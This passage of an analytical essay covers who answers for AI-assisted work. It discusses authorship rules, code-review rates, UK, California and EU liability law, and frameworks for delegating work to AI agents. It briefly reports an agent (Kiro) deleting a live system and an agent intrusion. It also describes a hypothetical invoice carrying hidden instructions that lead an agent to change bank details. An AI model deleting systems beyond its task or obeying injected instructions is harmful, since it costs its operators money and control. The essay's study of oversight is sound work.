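Medical journals reached a similar conclusion about who can be an author. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says an author must have contributed substantially to the study's design or data, drafted the paper or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, and Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* confirms that AI tools still cannot be authors. The journal publisher Longwoods, in wording adapted from ICMJE's, explains that AI tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

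An AI system could plausibly meet the first two criteria, since it can analyse data and draft text. It could also generate the sentence "I agree to be accountable". But if the results turned out false, an investigator could not rely on the system's account of what it had done, and a journal could not impose any consequence it would have reason to care about. It therefore could not take part in accountability as Bovens defines it.

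Unlike the kernel project, the journals tie credit to accountability. Holm signs for Keller's patch without having written any of it, whereas a professor who only vouches for a colleague's paper does not qualify as an author. The journals therefore do not list a machine as an author, even if it did most of the work, and instead record its contribution in a separate disclosure.

ICMJE also expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. A doctor who doesn't understand the statistics in her paper can refer questions to the statistician. If an AI tool did the statistics, she has to understand them herself or find a person who does. Keller is in the same position with the agent's 16 remaining lines.

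### Whether people check what they sign

Anyone can sign for code without reading it, and the temptation grows with the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had set out to double its developers' output with AI. The developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the code is merged. The study estimates that by April 2026 each developer was producing about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

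If a developer who used to submit 100 changes now submits 180, these figures imply that the number colleagues review has risen from 89 to about 122, and the number nobody reviews from 11 to about 58. Reviewers seem to have been working harder than before and still falling behind.

The company's code did not obviously get worse. Changes that undo an earlier change rose to about 1.4 times their previous number, a smaller increase than in output as a whole. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others of similar size, and those changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval and merging. People who did review AI-written code were apparently checking it before they approved it. But developers undo only the mistakes that somebody has noticed, and these measures don't show whether the people who submitted the code understood it.

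Reviews are also scarce in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people with little stake in the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers in 224 organisations were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes, including those with no detectable AI involvement. People were typically about eight percentage points less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes, but this gap vanished when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it.

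The kernel has better protection than many of these projects because a maintainer normally has to accept and sign for each patch, much as Amazon now requires a second engineer to check risky changes. But the latest cycle had a record 18,533 changes, and the maintainers are getting help from AI too. A reviewing program called Sashiko now runs on many of the kernel's mailing lists, and the project has secured a budget to use Meta's language models for reviews, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). In the conference abstract *Citation Needed*, Google's Fuad Tabba (2026) writes that Sashiko finds real bugs but also reports some that don't exist, which maintainers then have to spend time disproving.

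Defenders of the rule can reply that a named person has good reason to check. Keller's name will stay on the patch for as long as the project keeps its records, and a maintainer who catches her submitting nonsense will trust her next patch less. She can also refuse to submit the patch and, unlike Rafaela Vasquez, can take a week to decide. This control makes it fair to hold her responsible and is the main reason the rule doesn't simply create a moral crumple zone.

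The reply is convincing for volunteers and established developers, but less so for newcomers, who have no reputation to lose, and for employees whose managers have told them to double their output. Such an employee signs in her own name, but the manager who set the target does not sign and may never hear from a maintainer.

Questioning the contributor doesn't fully solve the problem either. She could paste the maintainer's questions into a chatbot and send back its answers, which might be better than her own. A maintainer with doubts could ask her to explain the patch in a live conversation, but nobody could do that for 18,533 changes.

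## Three laws that settle in advance who answers

The Linux kernel's developers can make people take responsibility for AI-written code only because those people want to contribute to Linux. A legislature can assign responsibility to people and companies that never volunteered for it. The United Kingdom has done so for self-driving cars, California for lawsuits over harm involving AI, and the European Union for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, only California's law is fully in force.

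### The United Kingdom: responsibility moves with control

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have met this standard, because it relied on Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road. The government may authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and must specify where and in what conditions it can do so.

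Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company (or in principle an individual) that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The entity must make sure the vehicle keeps meeting the standard for as long as it is in use. It must also be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on putting the Act into practice, suggests that being financially sound should mean having enough money for software updates and any penalties.

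If an authorised car drives in a way that would be an offence for a human driver, the car itself commits a "traffic infraction". Regulators must assume that they can prove nothing about that hypothetical driver's state of mind, so speeding counts as an infraction, but an offence that requires proof of intent does not. A car therefore needs agency only in the thin sense to commit an infraction. The entity faces the consequences, which can include a fine or loss of the authorisation.

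The *user-in-charge* is a person who is in the car and in a position to take control while it drives itself. She must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but she can take her eyes off the road and watch a film on the car's built-in screen. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. This immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if she walks away from the car. She loses it if she has tampered with the equipment so that the car will drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

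Some vehicles will carry only passengers, or nobody. A licensed *no-user-in-charge operator* has to oversee their journeys and detect and respond to problems. Using such a vehicle without a licensed operator is an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. The operator's staff may help from a distance, for example by identifying an object in the road. The Department for Transport writes that the driving system should keep "final responsibility" for how the vehicle drives while staff are helping. The department presumably means final control, since the Act makes the entity answer for the system's driving.

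### One journey and five possible crashes

Suppose Helen Marsh's car is authorised to drive itself on motorways in dry weather. She switches the feature on and starts a film. An hour later the car detects rain ahead and issues a *transition demand*, telling her to take control within a set time. The Act requires this transition period to be long enough for her to get ready and take over, but doesn't specify its length. Suppose it is ten seconds, the minimum in a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, alert her when it does, and deal safely with the situation if she hasn't responded.

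| When the crash happens | What is controlling the car | Whether Marsh is immune from driving offences |
|---|---|---|
| One minute before the demand | The car's equipment | Yes |
| Six seconds after the demand | The car's equipment | Yes |
| Two seconds after she takes over, because the car was already too close to a lorry | Marsh | Yes, unless careless driving after she took over also contributed |
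| Just after the ten seconds end, with the film still playing | The car's equipment | No, unless the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response |
| Twenty minutes after she takes over, because she misjudges a bend | Marsh | No |

Under the Act, driving at the time of a crash doesn't automatically put someone at fault. In the third crash, Marsh is driving, but the car created the danger, and a careful and competent driver might have been unable to avoid it.

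In the fourth crash she loses her immunity even though she touches nothing. The Act then treats her as a driver who did only what she actually did, so she isn't guilty of whatever the car did just because she lost her immunity. A prosecutor would have to show that failing to respond to the demand was itself an offence. If the car should have slowed to a stop but instead ran into the lorry at full speed, she may still be immune. Once she produces enough evidence to raise that possibility, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

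Otherwise Marsh must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. That could depend on a few seconds of the car's records, which she may have to get from the company. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that cars record when the feature is switched on or off, when the car issues a demand and when it detects a collision. Establishing whether a person or the system was in control is also fundamental to insurance claims, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

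The exact moment matters less to the injured lorry driver. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate victims if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Marsh's policy has to cover both her driving and the car's. But the lorry driver would generally have to prove negligence if Marsh was driving, which he would not have to do if the car was driving itself.

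The provisions on authorisation, users-in-charge and operators were not yet in force in June 2026, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The draft statement sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* noted that Parliament still had to approve the final version. The law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) reports that the government plans to have the full set of regulations in place in late 2027. Some smaller parts take effect earlier. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated passenger services began in May 2026 and that limits on advertising cars as "self-driving" start in January 2027.

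Uber and the British company Wayve have been running self-driving taxis in London since September 2026, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Anthony Gold thinks the insurer's automatic liability probably does not apply to these taxis, because somebody has to monitor the car. An injured pedestrian might therefore have to prove that the safety driver or a company was negligent. The safety driver has no immunity either, so her legal position is much the same as Vasquez's.

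### Whether people can take back control

The main objection to the Act is that it returns responsibility to people when they are least prepared for it. *Transition to Manual* (2014), a driving-simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, found that people took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Ten seconds may therefore give Marsh enough time to take the wheel but not to drive well. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on whether drivers can safely resume control, so it evidently considers the question open.

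The Act requires a long enough transition period and a car that copes if nobody responds. It also protects Marsh if the car returns control to her when she can't prevent a crash. These are substantial safeguards, and Vasquez had none of them. But suppose a deer runs into the road 15 seconds after Marsh takes over. The car is not at fault, so she has no immunity, and a court would compare her with a careful and competent driver, who would probably not have spent the past hour watching a film.

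The regulations could reduce this problem by requiring a longer handover period, though a car would then have to detect trouble sooner. A draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify the period they choose. Britain has not decided whether to set a minimum, so it is not yet clear how fair the handover will be.

### California: autonomy is no defence

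California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. The law, which Public.Law publishes as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants from using as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI covers machine-based systems with any level of autonomy. The law doesn't affect criminal cases or give anyone a new right to sue.

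In a negligence case, a defendant can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an independent event broke the link between their carelessness and the harm. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives the hypothetical example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. The software misreads a road closure and accelerates, and the car hits a pedestrian. Without AB 316, the company might argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. AB 316 bars that argument, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

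The law leaves all other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Suppose a tax adviser in Sacramento has an AI agent file a client's return, and the agent sends the payment from the wrong account. She cannot defend herself by saying the agent picked the account on its own. She can argue that no careful adviser would have expected the mistake, that the client's losses had another cause, or that the developer knew about the fault and hid it.

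The word "used" in AB 316 does not distinguish an adviser who chose the agent from a junior employee whose boss told her to use it. The employee could produce evidence that her boss was at fault, and a client would usually sue the firm, which has more money. But people whom the law stops from blaming the machine can still blame the person nearest to it.

Legislators acted before the defence had succeeded anywhere. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites Air Canada's chatbot case as an attempt to use it, but relies on a news report that attributes the tribunal member's paraphrase of the airline's argument to the airline itself.

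TechNet, an industry group, objected that AB 316 would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. In an earlier letter, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the legislature added the clause preserving other defences, which largely answers both objections. A company can still argue that it tested its system carefully, and a plaintiff who claims negligence must still prove it.

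Courts may still find it hard to separate the banned argument from the permitted ones. A defendant can't use "the agent decided this by itself" as a defence, but may be able to use "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would decide this". Lawyers will have good reason to recast the first argument as the second, and courts will have to decide when only the wording has changed. If OpenAI faced a negligence claim in California over something like the Medicare intrusion, it could still argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable. It would then have to explain why, given what it knew about its models, and that is a better question for a court than whether the agent acted alone.

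AB 316 therefore does not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its system did something nobody could have foreseen, a victim who has to prove negligence will lose. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill does not make a victim's case easier to prove.

### The European Union: duties attached to roles

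The EU's AI Act (2024) assigns duties to companies according to their part in making or using an AI system. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses it in the course of its work. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person should get credit.

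Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some of them into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override its decisions, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

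Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace.

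Neither article places a legal duty on the overseer. If the bank puts an untrained loan officer in charge of the software, the bank has broken the law, not the officer. This helps protect against moral crumple zones, because an employer can't satisfy Article 26 just by writing someone's name on a form. The overseer must have enough authority to reject what the software recommends.

Article 26 protects the people assigned to oversee the system, but not everyone who has to answer questions about it. An EU bank could give a small team at head office the authority to override its software and leave the staff who meet customers in the same position as the American bankers interviewed by Lee and colleagues, who had to explain refusals they could not change.

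These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Articles 14 and 26 will not cover many AI agents, because the Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use. An agent that repairs a company's cloud software, as Kiro did, would not normally be high-risk, however much autonomy it had.

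The AI Act also doesn't specify who compensates a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so the manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't at fault. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Whether human oversight works

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the most serious objection to rules like Article 14. Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Requiring such oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift blame from the people who chose it to those who work with it. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned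 oversight works.

Supporters of the AI Act can reply that it requires much more than a person's presence. The provider must make oversight possible, the deployer must choose and support suitable people, and other articles require the system itself to be accurate and robust. A bank that followed all these rules would be in a much better position than Uber was in 2018.

But Article 14 assumes that people who know about automation bias can resist it, which is doubtful when the machine is nearly always right. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes. Unless a bank tests its overseers with planted errors, as airports test their screeners, it could meet the formal requirements even if its overseers catch few mistakes.

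### What more autonomy changes under each law

Suppose a bank uses lending software that recommends refusals for an officer to confirm, and later lets the software refuse applicants by itself. Under the EU's approach, the bank is still the deployer and the software company the provider. More autonomy can require stronger safeguards, but it doesn't move the duties to anyone else. Under California's approach, an applicant who sued the bank over a refusal would still have to prove her case, but the bank could not defend itself by arguing that the software had acted alone.

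Britain has no comparable law for lending. Under one modelled on its rules for cars, the officer would no longer be responsible for refusals while the software was making them. She would become responsible again if the software passed her a case and gave her enough time to consider it. The law would apply only to kinds of loan for which the government had authorised the software, and only if a company had already agreed to answer for the software.

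The three laws are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of responsibility. Britain's immunity protects a person from prosecution, AB 316 limits what a defendant can argue when sued for damages, and the AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce. None of them makes the AI system a legal person that could be held responsible in place of its makers or users.

Britain's approach is the fairest to the worker, because it doesn't hold her responsible for decisions she was not supposed to make. It is also the hardest to copy. A motorway is a fairly well-defined setting, and the government can test a car there before it lets the driver look away. An office agent might draft a letter in the morning and move money in the afternoon, and its owner can give it new tools at any time. If an employer told staff that they were no longer responsible for such an agent's work, without first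 deciding who was, no one would be responsible, which is the problem the authorised self-driving entity exists to prevent.

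## Frameworks for dividing work between people and agents, tried on one team

The British, Californian and European laws determine who is responsible for some uses of AI, but a manager still has to decide which parts of a job to give to staff and which to software. Researchers and officials proposed at least three frameworks for dividing work this way in 2026. They differ in how well they distinguish agency, autonomy and responsibility.

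### Four questions about shared work

*From Assistants to Agents*, an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, proposes a "relational" framework for what it calls human–AI co-agency. In a blog post about the article, *Behind the Paper*, the author explains that in many workplaces people, software and the institution around them all contribute to what happens, so AI is neither a tool nor an independent actor, the two ways people usually picture it. On this view, looking only at the machine or only at its user cannot show who is responsible.

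A second post, *From Fear to Framework*, puts the framework's four dimensions as questions:

- *Initiative*: who sets the process in motion?
- *Decision scope*: what kinds of decisions have people delegated, and how much depends on them?
- *Oversight*: who can monitor, review, intervene or revise?
- *Responsibility attribution*: who remains answerable if the outcome is harmful or disputed?

Suppose a school uses AI to mark essays. Does a teacher submit the essays, or does the software mark whatever arrives? Does the software correct spelling or set final grades? Can the teacher change a mark before the pupil sees it? Whom should parents ask about a bad mark?

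The framework treats responsibility separately and usefully divides autonomy into initiative, discretion and freedom from supervision. Software that marks each essay as soon as it arrives has a lot of initiative, but it has little discretion if it only counts spelling mistakes, and a teacher may or may not be checking it. The author thinks the word "autonomy" can obscure these differences.

The framework includes a question about which decisions people have delegated, but none about agency, meaning what the software is able to do. At Amazon, the engineer's role let Kiro delete a live system, whatever anyone had meant to delegate. Someone could have answered all four questions carefully and missed that. The last question combines answerability, accountability and liability, although these can fall on different people. The examples from schools, hospitals and other sectors are presented as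 illustrations, not findings, so it is an open question whether the framework improves anyone's decisions.

### What passes along a chain of delegations

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, covers delegation where either side can be a person or an AI agent. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that settle who does what, transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and limits, make the purpose clear and establish trust.

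The delegator keeps dividing the job until somebody can check the result of each part. The delegator then finds a suitable person or agent for each part, agrees on how to monitor the work, and decides how much freedom to give, from strict instructions to permission to split the task again and delegate the pieces.

Suppose agent A asks agent B to arrange a business trip, and B asks agent C to book the flights. B checks C's booking and sends A a signed record of the check along with its own work. A then checks both B's work and whether B checked C properly. If C books the wrong date, A holds B liable even though C made the mistake, and B can claim against C. Permissions get narrower along the chain, so B might let C buy one ticket up to a fixed price but not use the rest of the travel budget.

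The person who wanted the trip cannot realistically inspect every agent in a long chain, so Tomašev and colleagues worry that a small misunderstanding could travel all the way down it. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. Current AI systems mostly comply with anything their safety rules don't forbid, so their zone is wide. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents question ambiguous requests and that chains contain "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

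This proposal separates agency from autonomy well, since it treats an agent's skills, permissions and freedom to choose as different things. But it equates responsibility with having accepted a task, so even a piece of software can become accountable. When B is an AI agent, "B is liable" can only mean that some person or company will pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should put up a financial bond before they start, but somebody normally has to give them the money. If B and C belong to the same company, B's claim against C would only move that company's money from one account to another. Stopping to ask a person is the more useful half of the firebreak, because it doesn't require software to be liable.

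### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched guidance for organisations that use AI agents, and it revised the guidance in May after comments from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

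IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions it can take with its tools and permissions, from its *autonomy*, the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal. A programming agent that can read any file without asking but can't change any has a fairly small action-space and a lot of autonomy. One that can browse the web and change files but needs approval for each step has a larger action-space and less autonomy.

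Responsibility stays with organisations and people throughout. Senior managers set the permitted uses and the limits, product teams build and test the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. This framework separates autonomy, agency and responsibility more clearly than the other two.

IMDA's framework still merges distinct ideas within both action-space and autonomy. It describes action-space as "authority, capabilities", which combines what an agent may do with what it can do. Autonomy in the framework depends on both the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement, so it combines discretion with supervision.

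Combining authority with capability does little harm if the two match, and much of IMDA's advice is about making them match. One example is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything else. IMDA also advises people not to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. Kiro had exactly the engineer's permissions, so it would have met that standard, but it would probably have failed IMDA's stricter one, that an agent should have only the access its task requires.

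Dayos, a software company, set its agent's autonomy separately for each type of internal IT request. It scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, withdrawing that access doesn't recover any files the person has already copied.

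### A theorem about accountability

All three frameworks assume that people can always arrange for someone to be accountable. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that this is impossible above a certain level of autonomy.

Their theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and applies only if the group contains a loop of influence with at least one person and one AI agent in it. For example, a doctor corrects a diagnostic model, and the correction changes what the model recommends to her next.

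The framework measures four kinds of autonomy, but only two affect the result. *Epistemic autonomy* is the proportion of the information in an agent's beliefs that is absent from its supervisor's beliefs. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent takes an action its supervisor would have been very unlikely to choose. Multiplying the two gives the agent's *compound autonomy*, so an agent that scores 0.8 and 0.5 has a compound autonomy of 0.4. The group's figure, written here as L, is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop.

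Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing responsibility for any type of outcome:

1. *Attributability*: only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
2. *Foreseeability*: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they knew and did.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share is above some minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

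Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof starts with the smallest loop, which has n members, and an outcome that only those members affected. They argue that each member has at least one autonomous agent blocking their view of the outcome, so none can predict it with a probability above 1 − L. The second condition limits each member's share to that probability, so the shares add up to at most n × (1 − L). The fourth condition requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible if L is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold they call the accountability horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

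One of their examples is a trading firm with ten people and eight agents, whose smallest loop has three members. L is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents became more autonomous and L rose to 0.70, the total could be no more than 0.90, and at least a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. This more autonomous version is the only one of their examples above the threshold. A hospital team scores only 0.175, and a government office has no loop. They also generated 3,000 random groups, and all behaved as the formula predicts. They acknowledge that this tests the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

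### Whether the theorem describes real organisations

The foreseeability condition is the weakest part. Suppose a roofer throws a tile into the street without looking. Given what he knows, it has a one in 20 chance of hitting someone, and it does. Nobody else is involved. The condition limits his share of the responsibility to 5% and assigns the other 95% to no one, even though there is no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a proper division always exists below the threshold, but to show this they have to assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which isn't true for most accidents.

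Foreseeability normally helps to decide whether someone is responsible at all, not how large their share is. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a principle from negligence law under which a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that he *caused* the harm. That probability is judged after the harm, using the evidence then available, and is quite different from the probability that he could have predicted it.

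The limit on prediction is also doubtful. If an agent approves 95% of invoices, a clerk who doesn't know how it decides can still predict an approval with 95% confidence. The paper's appendix includes a term for how common an outcome is, but the main argument leaves it out. Without that term, the limit is too low for common outcomes. For rare ones, the conditions can fail even without AI, as they do for the roofer.

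The model also leaves out most of what makes an organisation accountable. Its members are individual people and AI agents, so a company cannot have a share of the responsibility. People outside the loop get no share either, because the proof considers only outcomes that outsiders did not affect, but outsiders affect most real accidents. Uber's managers were not in any loop with the car on the night of the Tempe crash, but they had decided to put one person in the car instead of two. AI agents, however, do get shares. In the hospital example, the loop is one doctor and two models. If all three could predict the outcome equally well, the software would bear two-thirds of the responsibility, which would satisfy all four conditions but would not help the patient.

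Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that groups above the threshold could make coalitions responsible instead of individuals, and they mention that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for an entire harm. Organisations and courts already do this at every level of autonomy, so it is hard to see what would change at the threshold.

The paper is more persuasive about feedback loops than about the threshold. When a person and an agent keep adapting to each other, it becomes harder for anyone to foresee what they will do together. Tibebu and Shemtaga advise designers to stop agents from adjusting to a reviewer's responses while a decision is in progress, which is sensible whether or not the theorem holds.

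### An illustration: 1,000 invoices a day

The following team and its figures are invented. A wholesaler receives 1,000 invoices a day from its suppliers. A *matching agent* reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and drafts a message to the supplier if something is wrong. A *payment agent* sends the money. The team's three people are a clerk, a reviewer and a finance manager.

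| Action | Who can do it | Whose involvement it needs | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Matching agent, clerk | Nobody's | The clerk, who checks 40 invoices a day |
| Match | Matching agent, clerk, reviewer | Nobody's | The finance manager, who decided that differences of up to 2% count as a match |
| Query | Matching agent, clerk | The clerk's, before each message goes out | The clerk |
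| Approve | Matching agent, reviewer, finance manager | Nobody's for a match under £5,000, otherwise the reviewer's | The reviewer for invoices she approves, the finance manager for the rest |
| Pay | Payment agent, finance manager | The finance manager's, to release each day's payments | The finance manager |

The columns correspond roughly to agency, autonomy and responsibility. "Answers" here means "is accountable to the company's directors". The company owes its suppliers the money regardless of what is in the table.

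No agent appears in the last column. The matching agent approves most of the invoices, but the finance manager answers for those approvals because he wrote the rule that allows them. Under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, the agent would be accountable for them, but the directors would still question the finance manager.

### Authority, information and time

Under Artzt and deVadoss's test, naming someone in the last column achieves little unless that person has the authority, information and time to intervene. The reviewer has the authority to reject an invoice, and she can see the order and the delivery record. Whether she has the time depends on how many invoices reach her. Each review takes six minutes. If 5% of invoices need review, she has 50 a day, which take five hours of her seven-and-a-half-hour day. If 20% need review, she has 200 a day, which would take 20 hours, so she could not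 review them all.

She could review all 200 in two and a quarter minutes each, or review 75 properly and leave 125, which would leave 625 waiting by the end of the week. The software's default then matters a great deal. If it pays any invoice she hasn't reached by the evening, her silence counts as approval, and she seems to have accepted invoices she never opened. If it holds them, suppliers get their money late, but no false invoice gets through just because she ran out of time. IMDA recommends blocking actions by default when a supervisor is unreachable, and a supervisor with 20 hours of work is almost as hard to reach. To keep up, the company would need three reviewers or far fewer exceptions.

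IMDA also recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. If the reviewer's average time falls from six minutes to two, she is probably rushing. If she rejects fewer proposals, the reason is harder to tell, because she may have stopped reading or the agent may have improved. Planting a few errors in the proposals would help to show which.

The finance manager can stop the day's payments, but he doesn't have time to check them all. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 payments would take more than eight hours. If he releases them without checking, his approval is a formality. He would do better to check only unusually large payments and those going to a new or changed bank account. Twelve of these at five minutes each would take an hour. He could then fairly answer for those 12 decisions and for the choice not to check the others.

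The clerk has limited information because he checks only 40 invoices a day. Suppose the matching agent misreads 1% of invoices, or about ten a day. The clerk's sample has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Over five days the chance rises to 87%, so he would probably notice a steady fault within a week. He can answer for whether he did the sampling and reported what he found, but it would be unfair to blame him for a misread invoice that was never in his sample.

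### Changing one column at a time

Suppose the IT department lets the matching agent edit suppliers' bank details so that it can correct typing errors. This changes only the column for who can act, since the agent needs no more approvals than before and the same people are answerable for its work. But a fraudster could now send an invoice with hidden instructions that lead the agent to replace an account number. If the finance manager's list didn't show the change, he would release the money without knowing about it. He would still have the authority and time to stop the payment, but not the information he needed. The company should either withdraw the access or add a row for changes to bank details that requires the clerk to phone the supplier before any change takes effect.

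Now suppose that exceptions have reached 20% and the finance manager raises the permitted difference from 2% to 10%, which brings them back to 5%. The matching agent now has more autonomy, because 150 more invoices a day go through without a person checking them, although neither agent can do anything new. The reviewer can do her job again. She cannot answer for invoices that no longer reach her, so the finance manager has to, and he should know what his decision costs. If those invoices overcharge by an average of £12, the company loses £1,800 a day, which would easily pay for two more reviewers.

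Finally, suppose he announces that the reviewer will answer for all payments from now on, but leaves the agents and the approvals as they were. She has no authority to stop the day's payments, sees only 50 of the 1,000 invoices, and has two and a half hours left to look at the other 950. If a large payment goes wrong, she will be in a position much like Elish's moral crumple zone. The change could work if she got the power to hold payments, a list of the unusual ones and a colleague to share her reviews, but that would mean changing the other two columns as well.

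### What such a table misses

A table like this stays the same when the working arrangement changes. For example, the reviewer comes to trust a supplier and stops reading its invoices, or she goes on holiday and the clerk approves invoices under her login. The company that sells the matching agent updates its model overnight. *Behind the Paper*, by the co-agency framework's author, similarly argues that accountability can erode while people are still present, because their roles have become blurred.

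Tomašev and colleagues would make the arrangement flexible. An agent with a good record would face fewer checks, and one whose performance dropped would lose permissions at once. This could work well for agents, but people need to know in advance what they are answerable for, which is difficult if the division of work changes every hour. The invoice team could instead agree on when to revise the table. Obvious occasions are an absence, a new version of either agent, and any week in which more than 7.5% of invoices need review, the most one reviewer can handle.

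Bainbridge's warning about getting out of practice also applies to a reviewer who sees only unusual invoices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work an agent could have done, to keep up their skills. Reviewing twenty ordinary invoices a day would take her two hours. She has that time when 5% of invoices need review, but this practice would be the first thing cut when that share rose.

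The more serious objection is that the table deals with one action at a time, while some failures come from how agents interact. Suppose the payment agent sends £3,000 to a supplier, but the bank's confirmation doesn't arrive, so the agent reports that the payment failed. The matching agent then resubmits the invoice with a new reference number, and the supplier is paid twice. Both agents did what their rows allow, and no row covers the handover between them. IMDA gives the example of one agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue. It warns that testing each agent alone will not predict how several behave together.

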